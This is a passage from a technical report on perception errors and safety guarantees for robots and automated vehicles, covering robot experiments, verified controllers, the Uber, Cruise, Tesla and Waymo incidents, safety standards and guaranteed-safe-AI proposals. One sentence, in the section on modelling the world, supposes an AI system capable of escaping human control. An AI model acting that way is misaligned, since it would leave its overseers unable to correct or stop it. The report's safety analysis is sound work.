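The comparison is still good evidence about the cause, because the robot, task and training method were the same and only the image data differed. But Kim and colleagues chose a task in which temperature is hard to judge from colour, so the failure rate doesn't measure how often a household robot would face such a task.

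### Why 87% accuracy hid the problem

An engineer might have tested the colour images beforehand by training a classifier to label them as safe or overheated. Such a classifier labelled 87% of the wax images correctly, which sounds adequate.

Suppose 85 of 100 images show safe wax and 15 show overheated wax. A classifier that labels 83 of the safe images and 4 of the overheated ones correctly has an accuracy of 87%, although it misses 11 of the 15 dangerous cases. Labelling every image as safe would give an accuracy of 85%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on the two kinds of image, is more informative. It is 62% in this example. Kim and colleagues measured 62.6% on the real images, where guessing would give 50%.

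They propose mutual information as a better test. In an earlier section, Majumdar and colleagues used the mutual information between observation and state to limit what any policy can achieve. Here the second quantity is the safety label Y, which is either safe or unsafe:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before observing X, and H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty afterwards. The ratio I/H(Y) is 0 if the observation gives no information about safety and 1 if it fully determines the label. Labelling every image as safe gives a ratio of 0, and the labels in the example above give only 0.11.

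Because H(Y | X) can't be computed exactly for images, Kim and colleagues train a simple classifier on the world model's image features, adjust its probabilities on separate data, and measure its average cross-entropy loss. Apart from sampling error, this loss can't be lower than H(Y | X), so subtracting it from H(Y) gives a lower bound on the mutual information.

| Observation in the wax task | Normalised mutual information | Accuracy |
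|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.221 | 87.0% |
| Infrared | 0.801 | 96.9% |
| Colour and infrared | 0.853 | 97.9% |

The accuracies differ by about ten percentage points, while the information differs by a factor of almost four. However, the lower bound can also be low because the classifier was too simple to find information that the images contain. The numbers for wax also come from only 40 recordings, and the final evaluation used only four of them.

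### Training with a sensor that the robot later lacks

The proposed remedy for the estimation gap was the filter that learned to predict infrared images. Its image features scored 0.15 on the information measure, no better than those of the ordinary colour filter, because colour images don't record temperature and extra training can't add it. The robot still lifted the pan in all 20 trials with this filter.

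The measure therefore indicates whether the filter can estimate how close the danger is, but not whether it will act safely. Lifting the pan is safe at any temperature, so the world model only had to learn that the wax cools when the robot lifts the pan and heats up when the pan stays in place. It learned this from the infrared images during training. If hot and cold wax had required opposite actions, the same training could not have helped.

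Without infrared images, the filter couldn't time the lift well. It took over at an average brightness of 0.52, compared with 0.70 for the filter that had them, and the spread in brightness at takeover was almost three times as large. A robot that had to melt the wax without overheating it would often stop too soon.

### Pouring from an opaque bottle

In the second experiment, a learned policy tilts a bottle that may contain rice. One world model receives only colour images, and the other also receives readings from a touch sensor, which help show whether the bottle is full. More than five grains on the table count as a spill.

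The policy proposes 16 actions at a time. The world model predicts the resulting images, and a classifier estimates the probability of a spill in each. If the highest probability is below a threshold, the robot carries out the first eight actions and repeats the check. Otherwise it holds still.

On recorded data, the colour model predicted the outcome correctly in 98.2% of cases and the model with touch in 98.5%. The published figures imply that the two disagreed in fewer than 1% of cases. When they disagreed, the model with touch was right about three times out of four. But Kim and colleagues also recorded 50 pours that ended in a spill, and for many of these the colour model gave a lower probability of a spill than the model with touch did.

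They used conformal prediction to choose the threshold without retraining the model, aiming to let through at most 12% of the actions that lead to a spill. They set the threshold at the sixth lowest of the 50 predicted probabilities, so a new action that leads to a spill gets through with a probability of 6/51, or 11.8%. The threshold was 0.24 for the model with touch and 0.02 for the colour model, so the colour filter has to stop the robot whenever the predicted chance of a spill reaches 2%.

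| Bottle | Filter | Robot poured | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Colour | 7 of 50 | 6% to 27% |
| Full | Colour and touch | 7 of 50 | 6% to 27% |
| Empty | Colour | 9 of 50 | 9% to 32% |
| Empty | Colour and touch | 30 of 50 | 45% to 73% |

With a full bottle, both filters let through 14% of the pours, close to the target. With an empty bottle, the colour filter blocked 82% of the harmless pours and the other filter blocked 40%. The colour filter blocks pours from full and empty bottles at almost the same rate, as it must if the images look the same. The missing information made the robot less useful here but not less safe, because holding still is safe in both cases.

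The 12% target is also modest. With 50 recorded spills, the method can't guarantee anything below 1/51, or about 2%. At that level, the colour filter's threshold would be at most 0.02 and probably lower, so the filter would block even more harmless pours.

### A verified racing car and its missing laser readings

Kim and colleagues withheld a sensor on purpose, but in an earlier experiment with a small racing car, the building unexpectedly caused the missing information. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) verified neural controllers that steer the car through a hallway using only LiDAR distances, then used the same controllers to drive the real car.

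The verified system consists of equations of motion for a car with a top speed of about 2.4 m/s, a formula for the length of each ray in an ideal hallway, and a network with two hidden layers. The car starts anywhere in a 20 cm range in the middle of the hallway, drives for 7 s, and makes one right-angled turn in that time. The safety property is that the car never comes within 0.3 m of a wall.

The car's sensor produces 1,081 rays per scan, but the verifier could handle only about 40. Near a corner, a ray may hit either of two walls depending on the car's exact position, and the verifier has to follow each case separately. To keep the bounds tight, it divided the range of starting positions into pieces between 0.1 and 0.5 cm wide. The network accounted for only about 10% of the computing time, and the car's motion and the laser rays accounted for the rest.

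Ivanov and colleagues trained twelve controllers with 21 rays, using the learning algorithm DDPG and a newer variant of it, TD3. They could verify seven. Each of the twelve then drove the real hallway ten times with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten times with them exposed.

| Algorithm and neurons per layer | Controllers verified | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces exposed |
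|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 | 2 of 3 | 28 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| DDPG, 128 | 0 of 3 | 26 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| TD3, 64 | 3 of 3 | 28 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| TD3, 128 | 2 of 3 | 27 of 30 | 27 of 30 |

The sensor model did not include reflections. When a metallic surface deflects a ray, the sensor receives no echo and detects nothing there, so the controller may steer towards a nonexistent gap in the wall. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) shows these gaps by comparing an ideal scan with a real one from the same position. They occur only where a ray meets such a surface at certain angles, which is one reason Geng and colleagues let their error bounds depend on the state.

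When the hallway's surfaces were covered, the verified controllers were safe in 64 of 70 runs (91%) and the others in 45 of 50 (90%). These results don't show the strong correlation between verification and safe behaviour that Ivanov and colleagues report for this setting. The verified controllers' six crashes also contradict the proved property, which forbids coming within 0.3 m of a wall. Ivanov and colleagues attribute the crashes to reflections that they couldn't eliminate.

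With the surfaces exposed, two verified controllers were among the worst: one was safe in none of its ten runs and the other in two. The verifier had needed smaller pieces of the starting range for these two. The other five verified controllers were safe in 45 of 50 runs. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that a network that needs smaller pieces is more sensitive to changes in its input. The learning algorithm could explain the difference equally well, because all five of the better controllers came from the newer algorithm. So did a controller that the verifier failed to analyse because the software crashed, and it was safe in nine of ten runs.

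To check the cause of the crashes, Ivanov and colleagues removed five rays at random near the turn in their simulator. Four controllers were then safe in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of the simulated runs. On the real track with exposed surfaces, the same four had been safe in 0, 4, 9 and 9 out of 10 runs. Missing rays alone are therefore enough to produce the crashes. Attempts to train controllers that could cope with missing rays did not succeed. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) later used one of the controllers in simulation, with three or five rays missing, to test safety monitors.

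Exposing the surfaces raised the overall crash rate from 9% to 37%. Both figures depend on the amount and location of bare metal in this hallway, so they can't be used to predict the crash rate in another building.

### Verified figures and measured collisions

Two studies from 2026 also ran analysed controllers on real machines. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a wheeled robot to reach a goal among obstacles. They penalised the average cost of the worst 10% of training runs instead of the average over all runs.

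After training, they check each state along recorded runs. Software computes bounds on the speed and turning commands that the network could give if every input were wrong by up to 0.01. They then simulate nine combinations of commands within these bounds for one control step. The state counts as safe if no combination brings the robot within 0.4 m of an obstacle. The safety rate is the share of states that pass.

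| | Simulation | Real robot, 500 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rate | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| Runs with a collision | 1.7% | 8.0% |
| Runs that reached the goal | 98.3% | 90.0% |

Collisions became almost five times as frequent while the safety rate stayed the same, so the rate evidently doesn't capture what went wrong. He et al. nevertheless take the steady rate as a sign that the policy keeps its margins on the real robot. They attribute the lower success rate to sensor noise and delays in carrying out commands. The check includes no delays, and its error bound of 0.01 matches a noise setting from training, not measured sensor errors.

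Averaging over states also makes dangerous moments hard to see. The reported computing times imply about 90 states per run, most of them far from any obstacle. Even in the real runs that ended in a collision, 91% of the states passed the check. In simulation, one comparison method had a higher safety rate than another (98.4% against 97.4%) but collided in more runs (15% against 4%). He and colleagues state that the check tests single time steps and is not a proof about the closed loop.

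In *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026) train very small networks, with two hidden layers of 2 to 32 neurons each, to balance a pole on a cart and to fly a quadrotor. They test each network on randomly drawn simulated runs, add any failures to the training set and train again. Once a network passes, they claim, at a chosen confidence level, that at most a fraction ε of whole runs from the same distribution would be unsafe or perform worse than a stated minimum. They report that the networks then controlled the real cart and quadrotor safely without further training.

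As with the physical lane-following test by Ma and colleagues, success on hardware doesn't confirm the assumptions behind the guarantee. The simulated runs multiply each sensor reading by 1 + w, where w is drawn anew at every step from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 5%. The error therefore shrinks to zero as the reading does. A real angle sensor mounted half a degree off would instead have the same error in every reading. When the pole leans by one degree, the simulated error has a standard deviation of 0.05 degrees, so the simulations would almost never include an error of half a degree, which is ten standard deviations from the mean.

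## Records of perception failures in deployed vehicles

The researchers in the previous section either chose what to hide from their robots or could cover the metal that caused the trouble. Nobody has that control on public roads, and outsiders learn what a vehicle perceived only if an investigator obtains its data. The crashes below show which errors a safety proof would have to allow for, and whether a bounded error set chosen beforehand would have contained them. They don't refute any proof, because none of the vehicles ran a formally verified controller.

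### The Uber test vehicle in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was travelling at about 45 mph (20 m/s) with a safety operator behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data. The timeline below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

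| Seconds before impact | Class assigned to the pedestrian | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary | none |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary | none |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane | none |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and unknown | alternates between the two | none |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary | none |
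| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane | none |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane | plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | bicycle | into the car's lane | suppresses braking for 1 s |
| 0.2 | bicycle | into the car's lane | sounds an alert, slows gradually |

The car's laser sensor, radar and cameras reported no faults, and the software detected her more than 100 m away. The software's mistake was in how it used an object's class. It predicted where an object would go by combining the object's earlier positions with a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. Each reclassification therefore left the software with her position but not her speed, as with the single still frame in the first section, even though the car had already received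 the observations that would have revealed her speed.

Part of this error was small, since treating a walking pedestrian as stationary gets her velocity wrong by less than 2 m/s. If the software had allowed for every detected object moving at up to 2 m/s in any direction, the possible paths would have included hers, whatever class it assigned her. However, Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s², building up at 5 m/s³, so the car needed about 42 m and 3.6 s to stop. An object moving at 2 m/s covers about 7 m in that time, so the car would have had to slow down for every object within 7 m of its lane, which on a city street means most of the time.

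A narrower set would have had to depend on the class, and no distance between "bicycle" and "pedestrian" exists for a proof to bound. The modeller has to list which classes the software may confuse and then require an action that is safe for all of them. In this case, the list for a pedestrian would have needed to include vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. The model would also have needed to let the class change several times within three seconds, because those changes erased the software's estimate of the pedestrian's speed.

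Uber's system suppressed braking for one second to avoid violent manoeuvres after false alarms, but this delay mattered less than the earlier errors. Based on the speeds in the timeline, the car could have stopped in time if it had started braking a little over 2 s before impact. Braking immediately at 1.2 s, within Uber's limits, would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph.

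The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road while she was distracted by her phone, rather than a perception failure. It listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment among the contributing factors. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes. According to Fortune (2019), the company told investigators that the new version would have braked more than 4 seconds before the impact. That result comes from the same crash that prompted the changes, so it is weak evidence of how the software would handle other unusual pedestrians.

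### The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then classified the impact as a side collision, so the taxi followed its programmed response of pulling over out of traffic and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m). Cruise described this sequence when it recalled 950 vehicles the following month.

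A person was beneath the car, but the software inferred a collision with something beside it. A bound on the error in other road users' estimated positions doesn't cover this mistake, however large the bound is. A finite set of possible states could have covered it by including both kinds of impact for the same sensor readings.

The controller would then have had a safe choice, because staying put is acceptable after either impact, even if it blocks a lane. The two aircraft states behind the white frame, by contrast, require opposite actions. But the engineers would have had to anticipate a person under the car and decide which readings leave that possibility open.

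### Tesla's driver assistance in fog and glare

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes using cameras alone, while a human driver remains responsible. In October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, opened an inquiry into four crashes in reduced visibility. In one of them, a Model Y struck and killed a pedestrian, according to CarComplaints' *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*.

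By March 2026 the count was nine crashes, including the fatal one. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, such as glare, or warned the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers also revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

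The software did not detect a vehicle that was on the road, and the car drove on. Miao and colleagues found the same kind of missed detection in simulation. If a proof assumes that the cameras detect every vehicle within 30 m, the braking car's deceleration of 7.93 m/s² lets it stop within that distance from just under 22 m/s. Thicker fog reduces both the detection range and the safe speed, so the car needs an estimate of its current detection range.

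Tesla's software is supposed to recognise when visibility is impaired, but it has to do so using the same cameras whose view is impaired. It also has to warn the driver early enough to act. At 30 m/s, a driver who takes 2 s to react covers 60 m before braking and another 57 m while stopping, so the warning has to come almost 120 m before the obstacle for the driver to stop in time.

Tesla began developing an update the day after it reported the fatal crash, and later estimated that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. When NHTSA moved the inquiry to its second stage, an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles, it also raised concerns about the updated version and added six more incidents for review.

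In July 2026 NHTSA asked Tesla for much of what an engineer would need to choose an error set. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and which kinds of reduced visibility it can't recognise. It also asks why Tesla changed a visibility alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. Tesla's reply was due on 12 August. The timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), which runs past mid-October, shows no recall from this inquiry.

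### Waymo's recalls of 2026

Robotaxis run by Waymo, an Alphabet company, have no driver to warn. Several of Waymo's 2026 recalls concern situations in which the car probably located everything correctly but still estimated the state incorrectly.

In April an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove in. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that the software could fail to stop after detecting the water. A flood is impassable mainly because of its depth, which the surface doesn't show. An error bound on depth would have helped only if depth was a variable in the model. Waymo first tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps. These changes shrink Ω from the first section, so the car avoids conditions it can't assess.

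In June Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because they could enter closed freeway construction zones. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026) reports at least 13 incidents, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco. Some cars had driven past ramp-closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. A car can estimate its position to the centimetre and still be wrong about whether a lane is open, which is a yes-or-no variable and so cannot be wrong by a small amount.

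The problem returned in November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports two recalls of all 4,488 vehicles, one for entering closed freeway lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped when police gave hand signals. Days earlier, California's motor vehicle department had barred Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways. According to Waymo, nobody had reported a collision or injury from the closed-lane problem (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*).

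By Waymo's account, another of its incidents involved no perception error. In January a child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV in Santa Monica. Waymo says that its car detected the child immediately and braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting them. The case resembles the first section's example of a pedestrian behind a bus. No bound on the error of the car's estimates would have covered it, because the car had nothing to estimate until the child appeared. A proof would have to assume that a child could be behind every parked SUV and limit the car's speed accordingly. The reduction needed may be small, since at constant deceleration, a car that slows from 17 to 6 mph in a given distance could have stopped in that distance from just under 16 mph.

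### Crashes without a denominator

To justify an error set, an engineer needs to know how often errors fall outside it. Incident reports give the number of failures that someone noticed, but rarely the number of similar situations that ended well. Thirteen incidents at freeway closures would mean that Waymo's cars failed at one in ten if they had come to 130 closures, but at one in 10,000 if they had come to 130,000.

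Companies publish totals of miles and trips rather than perception failures. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) gives Waymo's figures of more than half a million trips a week and 170 million fully autonomous miles. Over those miles, Waymo says, its cars were 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD changed its mind mid-intersection* (2026) reports Tesla's claim that cars using FSD were 4.1 times less likely to crash than manually driven ones over 100 million km in Europe. Tesla's comparison measures the software together with a driver who corrects some of its mistakes. Those corrected mistakes are perception errors too, but they don't appear in a crash count.

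Even an accurate average can hide a hazardous condition. Suppose a system crashes once per million miles in clear air and 100 times per million miles in fog, and fog makes up 0.1% of its driving. Its overall rate is then about 1.1 crashes per million miles, only 10% higher than its rate in clear air.

NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024. Those figures could be used to calculate an overall crash rate for FSD, but the request doesn't break down the miles by visibility, so the rate in fog or glare would remain unknown. The crash count is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA thinks this may have led to under-reporting.

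Public records of some crashes lack the information needed to classify them. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths in crashes where a Tesla was stationary in a live lane with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons from its reports. When a Tesla hit a parked patrol car at a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, in October 2026, the driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on. Digital Trends notes that investigators had not confirmed this, so it isn't yet clear whether the driver's perception or the system's failed.

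The severity of the harm also determines which errors investigators study. Braking for an obstacle that isn't there and missing a real one are both perception errors, but the first injures fewer people. In July 2026 NHTSA closed an inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026). Adjusting a detector to raise fewer false alarms usually makes it miss more real obstacles. In its July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla whether the company's adjustments had that effect.

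The same letter requests counts of the visibility software's true and false positives and negatives on Tesla's training, validation and test data. These counts are the most useful denominator in any of the cases here. An engineer could use them to calculate how often the software misses fog or glare, but the result would apply to the images Tesla selected, and the mix on the road may be different.

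## How standards and research proposals state safety claims

NHTSA questioned Tesla only after the crashes. In industries such as nuclear power and railways, engineers have to answer similar questions before a system enters service. They do so in a safety case, an argument that links a safety claim to its supporting evidence and assumptions.

### A safety case for the braking car

The table below is a short safety case for the braking car. The braking threshold comes from the proof in an earlier section, while the test results and the weather figure are invented.

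| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The car stops before it reaches a stationary obstacle in at least 99.7% of runs |
| Operating conditions | Speed of at most 20 m/s, dry road, clear daylight, obstacle detected from at least 30 m away |
| Sensor assumption | No distance estimate in the run is more than 2 m too long |
| Proof | If full braking starts at an estimate of 28.2 m or less, the car has at least the 25.2 m it needs to stop |
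| Evidence for the assumption | 3,000 recorded runs in these conditions, none with a larger overestimate |
| Residual risk | At most 0.1% of runs break the sensor assumption, and 0.2% take place outside the operating conditions without the car noticing |

The 0.1% figure holds with 95% confidence, because if one run in 1,000 broke the assumption, there would be only a 5% chance that all 3,000 recorded runs satisfied it. The two residual risks add up to 0.3%. The true risk is probably lower, because the car often stops in time even after a large overestimate.

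A reviewer can accept the proof and still reject the safety case, for example because all 3,000 runs took place on the same road. The 0.2% is the hardest figure to support because it depends on how often the car fails to recognise fog or a wet road, and the recorded runs contain neither.

### Hazards without a component fault

The safety case above doesn't cover a broken camera or a leaking brake line. Carmakers use a separate standard, ISO 26262, for electronic faults. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken. These hazards can come from a gap in the specification of what the vehicle should do, or from an electronic element that is inadequately specified or doesn't perform well enough.

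The Uber crash in Tempe fits this description, since the sensors reported no faults and the software was working as designed when it discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions. Leaving the depth of a flood out of the model is closer to a gap in the specification, and overestimating a distance by 4 m is a performance problem.

The 2022 edition is still in force, but ISO registered a working draft of its successor on 3 July 2026. The draft covers driving automation from level 1 to level 5 where safety depends on complex sensors for awareness of the surroundings. It excludes cybersecurity threats, so errors caused by hacking the car need a separate argument.

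The scope neither requires nor rules out a formal proof. ISO has separate clauses on evaluating residual risk, recommending release and observing the vehicle in operation, so a proof could supply only part of the argument.

Other standards deal directly with proofs about neural networks. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) gives a methodology for assessing a network's robustness with formal methods, and ISO/IEC is drafting a companion on statistical methods. Another draft, ISO/IEC 42119-3, describes theorem proving and model checking as ways to prove properties of AI systems, especially in safety-critical applications. These documents help engineers produce proofs but don't require vehicle regulators to accept them.

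### What the European aviation regulator accepts

In its concept paper on machine learning (Issue 02, March 2024), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets out objectives for applicants and how it expects them to show compliance. The paper covers systems that assist people or work under human oversight. EASA doesn't yet accept networks that continue to learn in service, so an applicant's evidence always concerns a fixed network.

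Two of the objectives concern perception. Applicants should verify that the network is stable under disturbances such as sensor noise throughout its operating conditions. They should also test it in adverse conditions, such as snow or fog for computer vision, and on inputs outside the intended conditions.

For the tests in adverse conditions, EASA calls formal methods "promising" but says they currently appear to be "limited to local evaluations". A local evaluation covers small changes to one input. It might show that changing each pixel of one runway image by up to 0.01 moves the estimated offset by less than a metre. Such a result doesn't cover other images, or what happens after the controller has acted on the estimate. EASA suggests using formal methods to search for inputs that cause the network to make errors, then adding these inputs to the training data.

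Another objective asks for a bound on the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's error in development and in operation. EASA gives a bound that depends on the number of training images n and on the VC dimension d, which measures how complicated a pattern this type of network can fit. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is below

√( (d ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n )

For d = 100,000, a million images and 95% confidence, the bound is 0.55. A network with a 1% error rate in training could therefore have a 56% error rate in operation. Reducing the bound to one percentage point would take about 12 billion images. EASA acknowledges that these bounds are often too large to be useful for neural networks and suggests using test data instead. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,500 independent test images are enough to measure the error rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence,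 whatever the size of the network. Like the bounds on training error, this figure applies to individual images from the tested conditions, not whole runs.

EASA had also studied formal methods in a joint project with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, described in EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*. According to a page on a later EASA research project, the 2023 report identified formal methods as "efficient means to meet certification objectives". But the worked example was a network that estimates how long a part will last (Collins Aerospace, 2023). Its output doesn't control anything, so the example doesn't test proofs about a closed loop.

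EASA published a proposed Issue 03 in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. It adds systems that operate with no person present and reinforcement learning, the method used to train the braking controller (EASA, 2026). A separate proposal from November 2025 responds to the EU's AI Act with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) still described both as proposals and suggested questions for other regulators, such as where the limits of the operating conditions lie and whether the evidence covers abnormal and edge cases.

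In a US Federal Aviation Administration report, Paul, Prince and colleagues develop an assurance argument for an AI system that helps align an aircraft with the runway. The argument must show that the intended behaviour is correct, that the system behaves as intended in foreseeable conditions, and that nothing else in the system causes unacceptable harm. A camera's failure in low sun is relevant to the second point because low sun is foreseeable.

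### Guaranteed safe AI

A group of AI researchers wants quantitative guarantees to become the norm for far more capable systems. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that a system should come with three components:

- a safety specification, which states mathematically which outcomes are acceptable
- a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings
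- a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not.

Most of the proofs in the earlier sections have this form. For the braking car, the specification is that the distance stays above zero, and the world model consists of the equations of motion and the camera model.

Dalrymple and colleagues rate verifiers from 0 to 10 and world models from 0 to 5. A verifier that gives a sound bound on the probability of failure is at level 9, and a trained black-box simulator is a level 1 world model. By these definitions, the taxiing proof of Katz and colleagues combines a level 9 verifier with a level 1 camera model, and the verifier's rating doesn't measure how realistic the generated images are.

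The proposal represents an unknown state in several ways. Where data justify probabilities, the world model can contain a distribution over states or over whole models, like the beliefs in a POMDP. Where they don't, the uncertainty is called Knightian, and the model should cover the possibilities conservatively. For human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing possible behaviours and requiring the verifier to check every one. For a pedestrian behind a bus, the verifier would check both staying there and stepping out, without needing a probability for either.

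They also point out that even a perfect theory of physics wouldn't be enough, because safety depends on facts about the starting state. For example, physics alone isn't enough to predict whether a molecule is toxic to people, since that depends on the details of human cells. The modeller has to infer such facts from observations and allow for being wrong. For a camera, someone still has to justify the containment assumption that the model includes every state and image that can occur.

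### Whether anyone can model the world

One objection to this programme is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies.

Some researchers argue that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is provably safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a 238-step braking run and ε = 0.0001, this is 97.6%. By the same calculation as for the barrier conditions in an earlier section, a 99% guarantee over an hour requires ε to be at most 0.00000014.

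An engineer can use the formula to calculate how good the model has to be, but has to test the model to see whether it meets that requirement. Supporting that value of ε with 95% confidence would take about 300 separate hours of driving without a model error, and someone would have to know the true state throughout to notice an error. The hours would also have to represent all the conditions in which the car will later drive.

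The next reply is that an AI system capable of escaping human control would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, which suggests that sufficiently accurate models of the world are possible. This argument is weak for cars, because a car can kill someone simply by failing to detect them. And even if a network has learned an accurate model, people may not be able to extract it in a form they can check.

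Finally, Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every approach to safety, including testing, relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. In their example, a car drives a million miles without needing intervention, and one might conclude that it probably fails less than once per million miles. That conclusion no longer holds if other drivers become more aggressive around such cars. It is also weak to begin with, since a car with a higher failure rate can complete a million miles by luck. But a road test uses the real camera, so it doesn't need a formula for the images. Their argument shows that assumptions are unavoidable, but not that those in a world model are easier to justify than those behind a road test.

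### Provable probabilistic safety

He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, object to explicit models for a different reason. To include every rare case, engineers have to make the model so broad that it also contains many situations that never occur, and the resulting bound on the risk becomes too high to be useful. They propose to accept some failures and prove that these are rare enough:

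Residual risk = E[f(x)] < θ, with x drawn from P(x; φ, ψ)

Here x is a complete scenario, such as one drive, and f(x) is 1 if it ends in failure and 0 otherwise. E denotes the average, so the residual risk is the failure rate. The distribution P depends on the behaviour of the vehicle, φ, and of its environment, ψ. The paper writes π for the environment, but this report uses π for the policy. The threshold θ depends on the application. He, Fan and colleagues cite thresholds of one failure per billion flight hours for aircraft and one per 10,000 items for robots that handle objects.

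Latent variables such as fog are part of ψ. He, Fan and colleagues give weather a probability distribution, because it doesn't react to the vehicle, and suggest worst-case assumptions for people who do react to it. Ma and colleagues instead require safety under the worst-case visual conditions. Using a probability distribution gives a less cautious result, but the engineer must know how often each kind of fog occurs.

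Sampling alone can't establish very low failure rates. Showing a rate below one per billion flight hours with 95% confidence would take 3 billion hours without failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight. For this reason, He, Fan and colleagues suggest proving safety for a set of scenarios and sampling only the rest.

Suppose the braking car is allowed to crash in at most one run in 100,000. An engineer who relies on sampling alone needs about 300,000 crash-free runs to show this with 95% confidence. If a proof rules out crashes in 99% of runs, the remaining 1% can crash at a rate of up to one in 1,000, and 3,000 crash-free runs from that 1% are enough.

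The saving holds only if the proof is valid for the real car. If the sensor assumption fails in one of every 10,000 runs inside Ω, the proof does not rule out a crash in those runs, and they alone could produce almost ten times the permitted risk.

He, Fan and colleagues also show how to account for a simulator's errors. The residual risk outside Ω is below θ if the following four quantities add up to less than θ:

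- the failure rate in the simulated sample
- the sampling error
- the error from differences between the simulated vehicle and the real one, including its perception
- the error from differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

Read literally, the formula averages only over runs outside Ω without multiplying by the probability of such a run. The condition is still sufficient because the sampling error absorbs the difference, but in the example it would overstate the risk by a factor of about 200. Multiplying the average by the probability of such runs, 1% in the example, fixes this.

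The last two errors are harder to deal with. Suppose one real run in 10,000 involves a reflection that always causes a crash, and the simulator never produces it. The resulting error is 0.0001, ten times the risk permitted in the example, and more simulated runs don't reduce it. He, Fan and colleagues suggest ways to estimate such differences between the simulator and reality, but acknowledge that this is still difficult and that the approach can't assure real-world safety without those estimates. The model must include every dangerous image, as in a set-based proof, and also get the frequency of each one approximately right.

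### Monitors that check a proof's assumptions

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend that automated cars check, during operation, assumptions that engineers can't guarantee in advance. If a monitor detects that the operating conditions no longer match the world model, a backup system takes over. The backup system relies on weaker assumptions and has a more limited task, such as stopping safely.

*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin et al., 2021) treats a proof's assumptions as the "interface" between a verified closed loop and its real surroundings. Each monitor outputs its confidence that one assumption holds, and a formula combines these numbers. The monitors should be calibrated, meaning that an assumption holds in 95% of the cases where its monitor outputs 95%.

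Suppose the braking proof requires an accurate distance estimate and a dry road, and the monitors' estimated probabilities for these assumptions are 95% and 98%. If the assumptions are independent, both hold with a probability of 93.1%. If they are dependent, the probability is still at least 93%, so dependence can lower it by at most 0.1 percentage points.

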